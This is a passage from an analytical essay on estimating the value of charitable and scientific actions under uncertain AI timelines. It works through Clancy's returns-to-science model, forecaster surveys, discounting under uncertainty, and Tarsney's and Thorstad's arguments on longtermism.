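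Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. Suppose machines can do 90% of today's work, people have to do the rest, and output needs both in fixed proportions. Once every worker has moved to the remaining 10%, output is ten times today's level and stops growing unless people get better at those tasks. Growth of 30% a year would reach that level in about nine years. Davidson puts the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth below 50%, partly because people would have huge incentives to remove it, though he had spent little time on the question.

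A short boom could still matter a great deal. On Clancy's scale, a healthy year is now worth 2, and a tenfold rise in income adds 2.3. But the welfare gain could be much smaller than the growth in output. If factories mostly build more factories, output can grow very fast while people's consumption hardly changes.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

In the tenth wave of LEAP, held in June and July 2026, panelists forecast the effects of slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the experts' median answers.

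| Outcome | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, which is more than twice their recent rate but a sixth of Davidson's threshold. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10%. If 5% growth lasted from 2050 to 2100 and the population stayed constant, people would be 11.5 times as rich in 2100 as in 2050, compared with 2.7 times at 2% growth. The difference adds about 1.4 to the value of a healthy year.

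The panel expected almost no change in life satisfaction. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI progressed. Respondents pointed out that the financial crisis and the pandemic had hardly moved the average either. These forecasts are another reason to test an estimate with a weaker link between income and welfare.

These forecasts don't correspond directly to the two branches. AGI could still arrive in 2050 after slow progress up to 2030, so the gap between the columns probably understates the difference between a world with advanced AI and one without it. The gap also leaves out extinction, which the panel considered in a separate wave.

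### Late arrival in poor countries

Average gains also don't show who benefits first. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person was about 5 times as high in Britain as in Mali in 1800, and is about 25 times as high today. The essay cites work by Comin and Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries. Poor countries got the internet about 6 years after rich ones, a much shorter lag than for older technologies. But the gap has been widening between how intensively rich and poor countries use a technology once they have it.

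Automation is also less profitable where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, but not one paid $2,000 in Lilongwe. In Coefficient Giving's model, a country's delay is the number of times machine costs must halve to overcome its cost disadvantage, multiplied by the time each halving takes. With a tenfold disadvantage and a halving every three years, the delay is about ten years.

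The central scenario has a ten-year delay and annual growth that reaches 18% under full automation. After 25 years, average income in developing countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Shortening the delay by one year would do as much good as saving 115 million lives. These effects are large mostly because of the growth rate. Ten years of growth multiplies income by 5.2 at 18%, but by only 1.6 at LEAP's 5%.

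The delay could be shorter if AI makes up for a shortage of engineers, or longer if poor countries never complete the transition. LEAP's experts expected emerging and developing economies to grow by about 6% in 2050 even with rapid AI progress, close to their rate in the 2000s. An estimator should therefore give poor countries their own path in the AI branch, with a later and perhaps smaller boost.

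### Four rules for what remains of an action

The second judgment is about A(t), the action's benefit in year t if AI has arrived. A(t) is easiest to express as a multiple k of B(t), the action's benefit in that year if AI has not arrived.

| Rule | k | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 0 | AI makes the action irrelevant, or nobody survives to benefit |
| Kept | 1 | The same benefit continues |
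| Amplified | Above 1 | AI makes the benefit larger |
| Reversed | Below 0 | The action now does harm |

Different rules can apply to an action in different AI futures, in which case the estimator can use the average k, weighted by the probability of each future. The rules apply only from the year AI arrives, so they don't affect benefits from before then.

### Saving a child's life now

Cancellation is a poor default for saving a life. Even if AI cures malaria in 2050, it can't bring back a child who died of it in 2026. If the child is saved and lives until AI arrives, the rest of their life is still a result of the action, unless AI kills everyone.

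Suppose the child would live another 65 years without AI, each worth 2 units, and AI arrives after 25 years. The first 25 years are worth 50 units whatever happens next. If the benefit is kept, the total is 130. If people become extinct when AI arrives, the total is 50. If AI gives the child another 70 years worth 4 units each, the total is 330. The rule reverses only if later life is worse than not living at all. For example, 40 years worth −1 each would reduce the total to 10.

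"Kept" is therefore a cautious default in futures without extinction, and "amplified" suits anyone who expects AI to extend lives. People disagree mainly about the risk of extinction and how good life would be after advanced AI arrives. They also disagree about whether to count the child's descendants, and whether parents who lose a child go on to have another.

### Raising a poor country's growth

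For growth, all four rules are plausible. Coefficient Giving describes four futures that might follow the initial period in which poor countries fall behind. If growth then stays high everywhere but income gaps stop changing, a country that was 10% richer stays 10% richer, and with logarithmic welfare its people keep the whole benefit. If poor countries quickly catch up, AI cancels the advantage from then on. If the boom fades, the gap closes more gradually. If growth keeps accelerating, an early lead could bring permanent power or stop mattering.

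Higher income can also bring AI's benefits forward. In Coefficient Giving's model, 10% higher wages make automation profitable about five months sooner. At 18% growth, those five months add about 7% to income. Measured in logarithms, the total benefit is 1.7 times that of the 10% increase alone, so the rule is called "amplified".

Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) gives reasons to expect less value from growth programmes if advanced AI arrives. Low-wage manufacturing has been the most reliable route out of poverty, and automation in rich countries could close it. For example, growth from garment factories could disappear when robots make the same clothes elsewhere. Demand for the minerals used in AI could also enrich corrupt elites, and AI surveillance could help them keep power. A growth programme that strengthens such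 a government could do more harm than good.

The type of growth therefore matters more than its size. Reliable electricity, skilled managers and working courts should make AI more useful, so growth that builds them fits "kept" or "amplified". A programme that only expands low-wage exports is closer to "cancelled". Reasonable people will still disagree, because the answer depends on whether AI's gains come mainly from ideas, which anyone can copy, or from expensive machines.

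### Lowering the risk of a catastrophe

Suppose an action prevents a pandemic that would have wiped out humanity in 2035, before advanced AI arrives. The action's benefit in every later year is the welfare of everyone alive then, so k is the value of the future with AI divided by the value of the same period without it.

In Growiec and Prettner's results, cornucopia is worth 1.8 times as much as a future without AI, assuming logarithmic welfare, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. Lowering the discount rate to 0.2% makes it worth 8 times as much. In their baseline, with θ at 1.5, it is worth only 0.3% more. Adding a 30% risk that AI causes extinction as soon as it arrives reduces these multiples to about 1.3, 6 and 0.7. Two people who agree about every risk can therefore disagree about whether AI makes preventing the pandemic more or less valuable.

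The rule reverses if the AI future is bad on balance, for instance because it contains vast numbers of suffering digital minds. MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* that survival is only as valuable as the future it leads to. People who accept this have to judge whether the AI future is good or bad on balance before choosing a rule.

The date of the danger matters too. Advanced AI may well remove the value of protecting against an asteroid in 2200, because a much more capable civilisation could probably deflect it anyway. By contrast, almost all the value of work to prevent an AI catastrophe lies in the AI branch, so an estimate that omits that branch makes the work look nearly worthless.

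### Leaving the branch out

Leaving out the AI branch because nobody can predict life after AI sets A(t) to zero, which is the "cancelled" rule. Clancy makes this choice openly, but the same choice is implicit in any estimate that stops at AI's arrival. Ignoring AI altogether is also a choice, because it gives B(t) full weight in every year, which is the "kept" rule.

The example here is the programme that raises everyone's income by 0.01%, which is worth 8 million raises a year. LEAP's forecasts imply about 36 expected years without AGI between 2027 and 2100, which leaves about 38 with it. The table uses 1.7 for amplification, taken from the example of a poor country, and an invented value of −0.5 for reversal.

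| Rule after AI arrives | Value up to 2100 |
|---|---|
| Cancelled | 288 million raises |
| Kept | 592 million raises |
| Amplified (k = 1.7) | 805 million raises |
| Reversed (k = −0.5) | 136 million raises |

The highest of the four figures is almost six times the lowest, although all use the same timeline. Weighting the rules at 30%, 50%, 15% and 5%, in the order of the table, gives an average k of 0.73 and a value of about 510 million raises. More than 40% of that value comes from the AI branch.

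## A full calculation: the long-run returns to science

Clancy's estimate of the returns to science uses every step described so far, and he publishes enough of the arithmetic for anyone to redo it with other probabilities. He estimates how much good a year of scientific research does and whether that outweighs the danger that new biology helps someone engineer a pandemic. He defines the value of a year of science as the welfare that would be lost if all science stopped for one year.

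He divides that value by the cost, about $357 billion a year for basic research worldwide, and compares the result with giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. On the logarithmic scale, that gift is worth 1/50,000 of a unit. A return of 100 means a dollar spent on science does as much good as 100 such gifts.

### The current epistemic regime

The "current epistemic regime" is Clancy's name for the period in which past trends still guide forecasts. It ends if AI transforms the economy, if civilisation collapses, or if the world changes so much that nobody can tell what a policy will do. The regime survives each year with the same probability, p, so the chance that it still holds after t years is p^t. Written out in full, the year-by-year formula from the first section is:

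V = sum over all years t of [p^t × n(t) × u(t) + (1 − p^t) × n′(t) × u′(t)]

While the regime lasts, n is the number of people and u is the welfare of each person; n′ and u′ are the same quantities after it ends. Clancy initially assumes that a pause changes neither p nor what follows the regime, so the second term cancels.

### How Clancy reaches 0.98

Clancy adds up three yearly risks. The largest is transformative AI, at 1.6%. Panelists for Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI essay contest gave probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranging from about 10% to about 45%, which is equivalent to a yearly chance of 0.5% to 2.9% over 20 years. A yearly chance of 1.6% gives 27.5% by 2043, the midpoint of the panel's range.

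Clancy adds 0.08% for extinction from other causes, using Toby Ord's 2020 estimates of a one-in-six chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes and a one-in-ten chance from AI. He adds another 0.3% for a major economic break. The economist Thomas Philippon found only one such break in productivity growth since the industrial revolution, in the 1930s, and Clancy counts that as one in about 300 years. The total is 1.98%, which he rounds to 2%.

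The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggests much lower rates. Its superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and their other answers imply a 0.9% chance of extinction from causes other than engineered pandemics. Together these imply a rate of about 0.05% a year. The experts' figures were 25% and 5.1%, or almost 0.5% a year. Counting every catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, instead of only extinction, raises the experts' rate to 0.7%. At 0.2% a year, roughly the middle of this range, the world would have a 50% chance of still resembling today's world after 350 years.

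Clancy thinks these rates are too low, because the regime could end in other ways and because the tournament asked only about the years to 2100. The tournament's AGI forecast is a stronger reason to prefer his figure. Superforecasters gave about a 75% chance of AGI by 2100, which implies a yearly chance of 1.8%, while their 2.75% chance of explosive growth implies about 0.04%. The two forecasts are consistent if most superforecasters expect AGI without explosive growth, but they lead to very different values of p. The AGI forecast is the better guide to the returns to science, because AGI could make the same discoveries even if the economy grew by only 5% a year.

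GiveWell, which evaluates charities, uses 1.4% a year for "temporal uncertainty", meaning the risk that catastrophe, political instability or economic change prevents a forecast benefit. Clancy points out that this excludes changes that only make a policy's effects unpredictable, and that it probably refers to the places where GiveWell's charities work. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* recommended keeping 1.4%, but with low confidence, and found related organisations using rates from 0.1% to 2.3% for existential risk. Joshi, writing for the charity analysts SoGive, preferred 2.3% for catastrophic risks but didn't consider the estimate resilient.

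The forum post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* derives 3.8% a year for AI alone from Ajeya Cotra's timelines. It also warns that the poorest countries might see little change for years after transformative AI arrives, in which case 3.8% would be too high for programmes there.

GiveWell's overall discount rate of 4% isn't comparable with Clancy's 2%, because it includes 1.7% for people being richer in the future and 0.9% for non-monetary benefits that build on one another. Rethink Priorities notes that the 1.7% disappears if welfare is logarithmic throughout, which leaves 2.3%.

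### The inputs and the 74-year lag

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of a healthy year | 2 + log of income relative to today | The scale used in earlier sections |
| Income growth from science and technology | 1% a year | Half of the US trend, after one-off gains |
| The same growth after a pause | 0.75% for one year | Share of inventions that rely on science |
| Population growth | 0.6% a year | A compromise between near-term and later UN projections |
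| Delay before science affects the average person | 74 years | 20 years to an invention, 54 for it to spread |

Clancy derives the 0.75% from patent data. About 24% of patents cite a scientific article directly, and he attributes 30% of the value of all technological progress to those patents because they are worth more than average. He guesses that a pause would halve this part of progress for a year. Another 50% of progress relies on science indirectly and would slow by a fifth. Overall, progress would slow by a quarter, so incomes would be 0.25% lower in every year after the delay.

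The delay has two parts. Citations in patents and the response of productivity to research spending both suggest that a discovery takes about 20 years to affect technology in leading economies. The benefits then take time to spread to the rest of the world. The world's average life expectancy is about 48 years behind that of the leading countries, and its average income about 60 years behind, so Clancy uses the midpoint of 54 years for this second part.

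Research done in 2026 therefore starts to benefit the average person in 2100. At a 2% annual risk of ending, the regime has a 22% chance (0.98^74) of lasting that long. The chance would be 35% at GiveWell's 1.4% and 59% at 0.7%. Most of Clancy's 2% is the risk from AI, which he puts at 1.6% a year. That alone implies that q is about 30%, and his other two risks reduce the regime's chance of lasting to 22%.

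AI that arrives at any time before 2100, whether in 2035 or 2095, cancels the whole benefit, because none of it has begun by then. Forecasters who agree about q and about the years after 2100 should therefore get nearly the same answer, even if they disagree about the 2030s.

Using one delay for everyone makes the result slightly too sensitive to q, since people in leading economies benefit much sooner. Suppose 15% of the world's people benefit after 20 years and everyone else after 83.5 years, which keeps the average delay at 74 years. The average weight on the first year of benefit then rises from 22% to 26%.

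### From 331 to 69

Clancy calculates the return with two models of health. These are the results before he adds any danger from new biology.

| Source of the benefit | Simple health model | Realistic health model |
|---|---|---|
| Higher incomes | 68 | 39 |
| Better health | 175 | 25 |
| Better health among richer people | 88 | 5 |
| Total | 331 | 69 |

A few steps reproduce the figure of 39. Raising the incomes of about 10 billion people by 0.25% adds about 25 million units of welfare a year. The regime has a 22% chance of reaching 2100 and would then last another 50 years on average, so the years after 2100 count as 0.22 × 50, or about 11 full years. The expected benefit over those years is about 280 million units. Dividing by $357 billion and multiplying by 50,000 gives 39.

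In the simple model, a pause permanently lowers population growth from 0.6% to 0.5967% a year. Health accounts for most of the 331 because this difference compounds. Much of the health share is the welfare of people who would never be born, because earlier deaths leave fewer people to have children.

The realistic model keeps births at 130 million a year regardless of scientific progress, so it counts only lives that end early. Health gains also shrink as people approach a maximum age of 120, and the population eventually levels off at about 13 billion. Clancy prefers this model because it fits population forecasts better and depends less on the distant future. He concedes that it understates the return for anyone who thinks additional people matter, and that the truth is probably somewhere between the two models.

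### Adding the risk of engineered pandemics

Clancy assumes that, from about 2038, more people will be able to engineer deadly viruses. He calls the period from then until the regime ends the "time of perils", during which everyone faces an extra yearly chance of death, d. A year of science brings the start of this period forward by a year, while the benefits of that science still take 74 years to reach the average person.

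To estimate d, he starts with the tournament's pandemic forecasts and adjusts them for AI. For example, the experts gave a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100, but that figure includes futures in which AI transforms the world first. In futures where it doesn't, he calculates a risk of 14.6%. He then assumes that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of people kill 2% on average, and that larger ones that don't cause extinction kill 20% on average.

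| Whose forecasts | Extra yearly chance of death | Return, simple model | Return, realistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added danger | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

The superforecasters' figure is equivalent to one pandemic every 48 years as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021, and the experts' figure to one every two and a half years. Science does more good than harm in both cases. The return falls to zero only when d reaches about 0.15% in the simple model or about 0.13% in the realistic one.

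These results assume that stopping science would delay the danger. If the dangerous knowledge is already in published papers, a pause wouldn't prevent anything. With the experts' forecasts, the simple model's return would then be 305 instead of 239.

### What the long-run future is worth

Extinction changes the calculation because it also destroys everything that would have happened after the regime ended. The second term of the formula no longer cancels, and the return to science falls by:

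loss = d_x × (1 − p) / (1 − p × (1 − d_x)) × E

Here d_x is the yearly chance that an engineered pandemic causes extinction, and E is the value of the whole future after the regime. When d_x is small, the fraction is close to 1, so the loss is roughly d_x × E.

Clancy measures E in years of the world's current welfare. In the realistic model, a year of science is worth about 0.03 of those years, or 11 days of everyone's life today. Dividing the benefit by the risk gives the value of E at which science breaks even.

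| Whose forecasts | Yearly extinction risk | Break-even E, simple model | Break-even E, realistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 91,000 years | 19,000 years |
| Experts | 1 in 4,400 | 472 years | 95 years |

If E is larger than the break-even value, the world would be better off without the extra year of science. Suppose 8 billion people live on after the regime, with incomes growing by 1% a year. With Davidson's discount rate of 0.2% for major disruption, that future is worth about 1,750 years of current welfare. The extra year of science is then harmful on balance under the experts' forecasts but clearly beneficial under the superforecasters'. In the realistic model, it would be harmful under the superforecasters' forecasts only if the discount rate were below about 0.05%.

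That future is modest, with no larger population and no boom. If income were ten times today's, each year would count 2.2 times as much. Giving even a one-in-a-trillion chance to humanity filling the galaxy for billions of years would put E far above every threshold in the table.

Clancy puts three-to-one odds on the superforecasters being right. Tournament participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower extinction risks. Those most worried about AI also gave a 0.14% chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, killing a tenth of humanity, while the least worried gave 0.01%. The difference looks more like general pessimism than knowledge of asteroids. In an earlier study, biosecurity experts and futurists gave probabilities that implied about 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, and apparently only one occurred. Clancy admits that this is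 thin evidence for a judgment about extinction, but the tournament also had only 14 biosecurity experts.

Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would produce defences soon enough to shorten the dangerous period. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He declines to turn this into an expected value because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. He would rather fund science and biosecurity as separate goals.

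He declines to make the calculation, but it is short. If there is a 6% chance that the experts' risk applies, the extinction risk for the year of science is about 1 in 70,000, which puts the break-even value of E at roughly 2,000 years. The break-even value rises to about 2,700 years if the dangerous period starts in 15 years, since the regime may have ended by then. At a 0.2% discount rate, the future is worth 1,750 years, so the benefits of science narrowly outweigh the risk. At 0.1%, the future is worth about 6,000 years, and the risk outweighs the benefits.

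This version leaves out the chance that faster science lowers the risk, which could reverse the second result. In Clancy's model, a programme that brings the danger forward by a year has to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to make up for it. He estimates that a typical year of science cuts ordinary mortality risk by only about 0.26%. His 6% still leaves extinction risk too large to ignore, and the answer still depends on how much the future is worth.

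### When the sum has no limit

The simple model's answer also depends heavily on p. In that model, the expected number of future years of life in the current regime, for each person alive today, is:

life-years per person = 1 / (1 − p × 1.006)

The 1.006 is population growth. The next table uses other values of p in Clancy's formula, without the added danger from biology. The last column shows the income benefit in the realistic model if the population stays at about 10 billion.

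| Yearly chance that the regime ends | p | Life-years per person | Return, simple model | Income benefit, steady population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 71 | 331 | 39 |
| 1.4% | 0.986 | 124 | About 1,800 | 88 |
| 0.7% | 0.993 | 960 | About 660,000 | 300 |
| 0.05% | 0.9995 | No finite sum | No finite sum | 6,800 |

If p is above about 0.994, the population grows faster than the regime's chance of survival falls, so the expected number of people living under the regime rises every year and the sum grows without limit. Any action with a permanent effect on income, however small, would have infinite value, so the model couldn't rank a year of science above a day of it.

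This failure comes from assuming that the population grows by 0.6% a year for as long as the regime lasts, which would mean about 3 trillion people after 1,000 years. With a steady population, the income benefit is finite for any p below 1. The failure is therefore not evidence about how valuable science is.

The superforecasters' figure of 99.95% and the experts' 99.54% are both above the limit, so an estimator who takes p from the tournament has to replace the population assumption first. Stopping the sum in a fixed year would also produce a number, but that number would depend largely on the year chosen.

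### The calculation with 2026 timelines

Clancy's 1.6% for AI came from probabilities people gave in 2023. To update it, the estimator can convert a current value of q into a constant yearly chance over the 74 years to 2100, then add Clancy's 0.38% for extinction and economic breaks.

| Chance of no AI by 2100 | Yearly chance of AI | p | Return, simple model | Income benefit, steady population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
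| 15% | 2.5% | 0.9709 | 60 | 13 |
| 20% (LEAP) | 2.2% | 0.9747 | 120 | 21 |
| 25% | 1.9% | 0.9776 | 200 | 29 |
| 30% (Clancy) | 1.6% | 0.98 | 331 | 39 |
| 50% | 0.9% | 0.9869 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 80% (Davidson's prior) | 0.3% | 0.9932 | Over 1 million | 310 |

Lowering q from 30% to the LEAP panel's 20% cuts the income benefit from 39 to 21. If the health benefits shrink in the same proportion, the realistic model's total falls from 69 to about 36. The lower q accounts for about two thirds of the drop. The rest comes from applying the higher yearly chance of arrival after 2100 as well, which shortens the time the benefits last.

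That second effect depends on the rule chosen for the years after 2100. With q at 20% and Clancy's other risks unchanged, the three rules from the section on yearly chances give these results:

| Yearly chance of AI after 2100 | Income benefit, steady population |
|---|---|
| Constant at 2.2% | 21 |
| Falling from 2%, as failures accumulate | 40 |
| Zero | 140 |

If the annual chance of AI arriving falls the longer it fails to arrive, which is the better default assumption, the result is almost the same as Clancy's 39. His q of 30% was higher than current forecasts suggest, but he also assumed that AI would remain just as likely to arrive each year after more than a century of failure, and these two differences nearly cancel. The 2026 timelines are therefore not a strong reason to reject his preferred estimate, though they make the years after 2100 more important to it.

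A funder also has to compare this return with the returns on other uses of the money. Coefficient Giving has lowered the bar for its global health and wellbeing grants from about 2,000 times the benchmark to about 1,000, and a return of 69 is far below either. But 69 is the return on average spending on science. A grant that makes scientific institutions work better could also improve research that other people pay for. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy cited a return of about 2,000 times as the basis for the funder's innovation policy programme.

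To reach the bar of 1,000, a grant has to do about 14.5 times as much good per dollar as ordinary research if the average return is 69, and about 28 times as much if the average return is 36.

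## Testing how far the answer depends on the probabilities

Moving q from 20% to 80% raised the income benefit in Clancy's model about fifteenfold, from 21 to 310. Most actions are much less sensitive to AI timelines, and some become less valuable as q rises. A few quick checks show how sensitive an action is and whether more work on estimating q is worthwhile.

### When q matters

In the two-branch formula, raising q by one percentage point changes an action's value by one hundredth of V(no AI) − V(AI). If the action is worth the same in both branches, q has no effect. The next table compares three actions, each worth 1 unit if AI doesn't arrive.

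| Action | V(AI) | Value at q = 10% | Value at q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters only without AI | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Worth half as much with AI | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Worth a thousand times more with AI | 1,000 | 900 | 201 |

The first action might be a research grant whose discoveries machines would soon make anyway. Its value is proportional to q, so it rises eightfold when q does, and any percentage error in q causes the same percentage error in the result. An estimator should therefore work hard on q when evaluating this kind of action.

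The second action gains only about 60%. At q = 10%, lowering V(AI) from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the action's value by about 40%, as large a change as moving between the two extreme values of q. A better estimate of how much of the benefit survives AI's arrival is therefore at least as useful as a better estimate of when AI will arrive.

The third action might be preventing extinction, as judged by someone who expects AI to lead to an enormous and flourishing civilisation. Its value falls by more than three quarters as q rises. Even at q = 80%, the no-AI branch supplies only 0.8 of the 201 units, so carefully projecting income and health without AI would be wasted effort. It would be more useful to question the value of 1,000 units assigned to the AI branch, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten.

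If both branch values are positive and stay fixed, moving q from 10% to 80% can multiply the result by at most 8 or divide it by at most 4.5. The benefit Clancy estimated rose fifteenfold over a narrower range of q because raising q in that model also lowered the yearly chance of AI arriving after 2100, which raised V(no AI).

The timeline matters most when an action does good in one branch and harm in the other. If V(AI) is −0.5, the action is worth −0.35 at q = 10% and +0.70 at q = 80%. It breaks even at q = 33%, so whether the action is worth taking depends on q.

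### Why averaging yearly chances misleads

Suppose an estimator can't choose between two timelines and gives each a 50% weight. One has a 2.15% yearly chance of advanced AI arriving, which matches the LEAP panel's q of 20%. The other has a 0.28% yearly chance, which matches Davidson's prior. The average is about 1.2%. If the estimator used that average for every year, the expected wait for AI would be about 82 years.

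The correct expected wait is about 202 years, the average of 47 years on the fast timeline and 357 on the slow one. The two timelines have equal weight, but the slow one accounts for 88% of the expected years. The next table gives the chance that AI still hasn't arrived.

| Years from now | Fast timeline | Slow timeline | Average of the two | Using the average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
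| 74 | 20% | 81% | 51% | 40% |
| 200 | 1% | 57% | 29% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 43% | 22% | 3% |

As in the earlier example of an easy and a hard problem, the yearly chance for the mixture falls as years pass without AI, from 1.2% now to 0.65% after 74 years and 0.32% after 200. Using the average for every year would be correct only if each year's chance were an independent draw from the two values. But the estimator is unsure how hard AGI is to build, and the difficulty doesn't change from year to year.

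The mistake hardly matters before 2100, since the two methods give about 52 and 48 expected years without AI. It matters much more for benefits that start late or last for centuries. In Clancy's model, an equal split between the two timelines gives an income benefit of about 165. Averaging q to 50% first gives 100, and averaging the yearly chances gives about 65.

The economist Martin Weitzman made the same argument about interest rates in 1998. Suppose the interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% for ever. A payment of $1 million in 200 years is worth about $137,000 today at 1% and $58 at 5%, for an average of about $68,000. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only $2,700. A single rate of about 1.35% would give the correct $68,000, and this rate falls towards 1% as the payment moves further into the future. Weitzman concluded that people who are unsure of the right discount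 rate should use a falling one.

Economists later argued about whether investors should average present values, as Weitzman did, or future values, which leads to the opposite conclusion. That dispute doesn't affect AI timelines, because the chance that AI hasn't arrived is the average of that chance under each timeline.

Even with correct averaging, the slowest timeline can determine the whole answer. Adding even a 1% chance that AI never arrives makes the expected wait infinite, much as Clancy's simple model has no finite sum when p is too high. An estimator should therefore report how much of the total comes from the slowest timeline. Discounting for other disruptions at 0.2% a year helps a little, cutting the mixture's total from 202 years to about 125, but the slow timeline still accounts for 83% of that.

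### How long an effect has to last

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) applies this kind of test to much longer periods. Tarsney compares two ways a funder could spend $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would save about 333 lives, which Tarsney counts as 10,000 healthy years. The other option is to try to make human extinction less likely, for example by paying for research on new pathogens.

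Tarsney assumes that the second option's only benefit in the next 1,000 years is to make humanity slightly more likely to survive them. If everyone alive worked only on survival for that long, they could surely raise the chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour. Multiplying the two gives an increase of 2 × 10^−14 in the chance of survival. Tarsney considers this figure far too pessimistic but uses it to make the case hard for longtermists.

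The benefit then lasts until a nullifying event, after which whether the action succeeded no longer affects the state of the world. Such an event can be negative, destroying the civilisation that the action saved, or positive, producing a replacement that would have arisen even if the action had failed, for instance because another intelligent species evolves on Earth. If these events happen at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so r works exactly like a discount rate.

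In the "steady state" version, people stay on Earth and enjoy 6 billion healthy years annually, for at most T = 500 million years. With p as the increase in the chance of survival:

expected benefit = p × 6 billion × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

The first two factors come to 0.00012 healthy years for each year that the effect lasts. To match the health programme's 10,000 healthy years, the effect has to last about 80 million years on average. The break-even rate is therefore about 1.2 nullifying events per 100 million years.

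In the "cubic growth" version, people start to settle other stars after 1,000 years. They spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and each settled star supports 300 million people. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, but this growth slows once they have settled the Milky Way. The break-even rate is much higher, at about 1.35 events per 10,000 years. The next table gives the value of the extinction research as a multiple of the health programme's.

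| Nullifying events per year | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

Making nullifying events ten times rarer multiplies the first column of results by ten, but can multiply the second by 10,000. This is because the effect lasts ten times as long, and by the end of that time people have reached up to 1,000 times as many stars.

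Tarsney thinks the true rate could plausibly be below the threshold for an expanding civilisation, though this is far from obvious. The threshold for staying on Earth looks extremely hard to meet, since the rate at which another intelligent species would evolve might alone exceed it. This threshold is also very sensitive to p. If $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the future supports 100 times as much value on Earth, the break-even rate rises to 0.6% a year.

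These thresholds treat r as a known number, and averaging over possible values changes the conclusion. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or lower. That combination alone makes the extinction research worth 47 times as much as the health programme. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future is robust for anyone willing to maximise expected value, but that it may depend on minuscule probabilities. Here, the chance that both conditions hold and the money makes a difference is about 2 in 10^20. A funder who ignores chances that small should choose the health programme.

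Tarsney also concludes that the long-run effects that deserve attention are probably those over thousands or millions of years, not billions. He adds that effects have a higher r if they are easy to undo or if someone else would achieve them later. The effects of institutional reforms are therefore likely to fade sooner than those of preventing extinction.

### Is the arrival of AI a nullifying event?

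Tarsney starts counting nullifying events 1,000 years from now, so the effects of AI that arrives this century would be part of p, not r. But the concept of a nullifying event applies equally well to the next few decades. AI's arrival would be one if the world afterwards no longer depended on what the action achieved.

A science grant would mostly stop making a difference once advanced AI arrives, because machines would make the same discoveries. AI's arrival is therefore a positive nullifying event, with a yearly chance of about 2%.

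For preventing extinction, the answer is usually the opposite. If humanity had died out in 2035, nobody would have been left to build advanced AI, so its arrival can't make the prevention irrelevant. AI nullifies the effect only if it kills everyone, and otherwise it may make the effect last longer by protecting people from later catastrophes. AI could shorten or prolong the effect of a political reform, because it might make existing institutions irrelevant or help a government preserve them indefinitely.

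For an action that might have permanent effects, the chance of surviving AI's arrival can matter far more than the date. Suppose AI has a yearly chance of 2.15%, and other nullifying events a yearly chance of 0.2%. AI's arrival has a 30% chance of cancelling the effect. Otherwise, it leads to a much safer world where nullifying events happen once in 10,000 years on average. Then:

expected duration = 1 / (0.0215 + 0.002) + (0.0215 / 0.0235) × 0.7 × 10,000

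The first term is the effect's expected duration before AI or some other nullifying event, which is 43 years. The second term adds about 6,400 years after AI's arrival. Lowering the yearly chance of AI to 0.28% reduces the total only from about 6,400 to 4,300 years. If the effect had no chance of surviving AI's arrival, the total would fall to 43 years. Even a 1% chance of surviving would add about 90 years, twice the 43 years in the first term.

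### Thorstad's challenge

The figure of 10,000 years in that example depends on the world becoming very safe. People who want to prioritise reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) often think the world is very dangerous now. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that high risk usually makes reducing risk today less valuable, because humanity would probably not last long anyway.

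His simplest model assumes a constant risk r per century and gives every century that humanity survives a value of v. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, which is 4 centuries' worth of welfare if the risk is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, including this century, so the action is worth:

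(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

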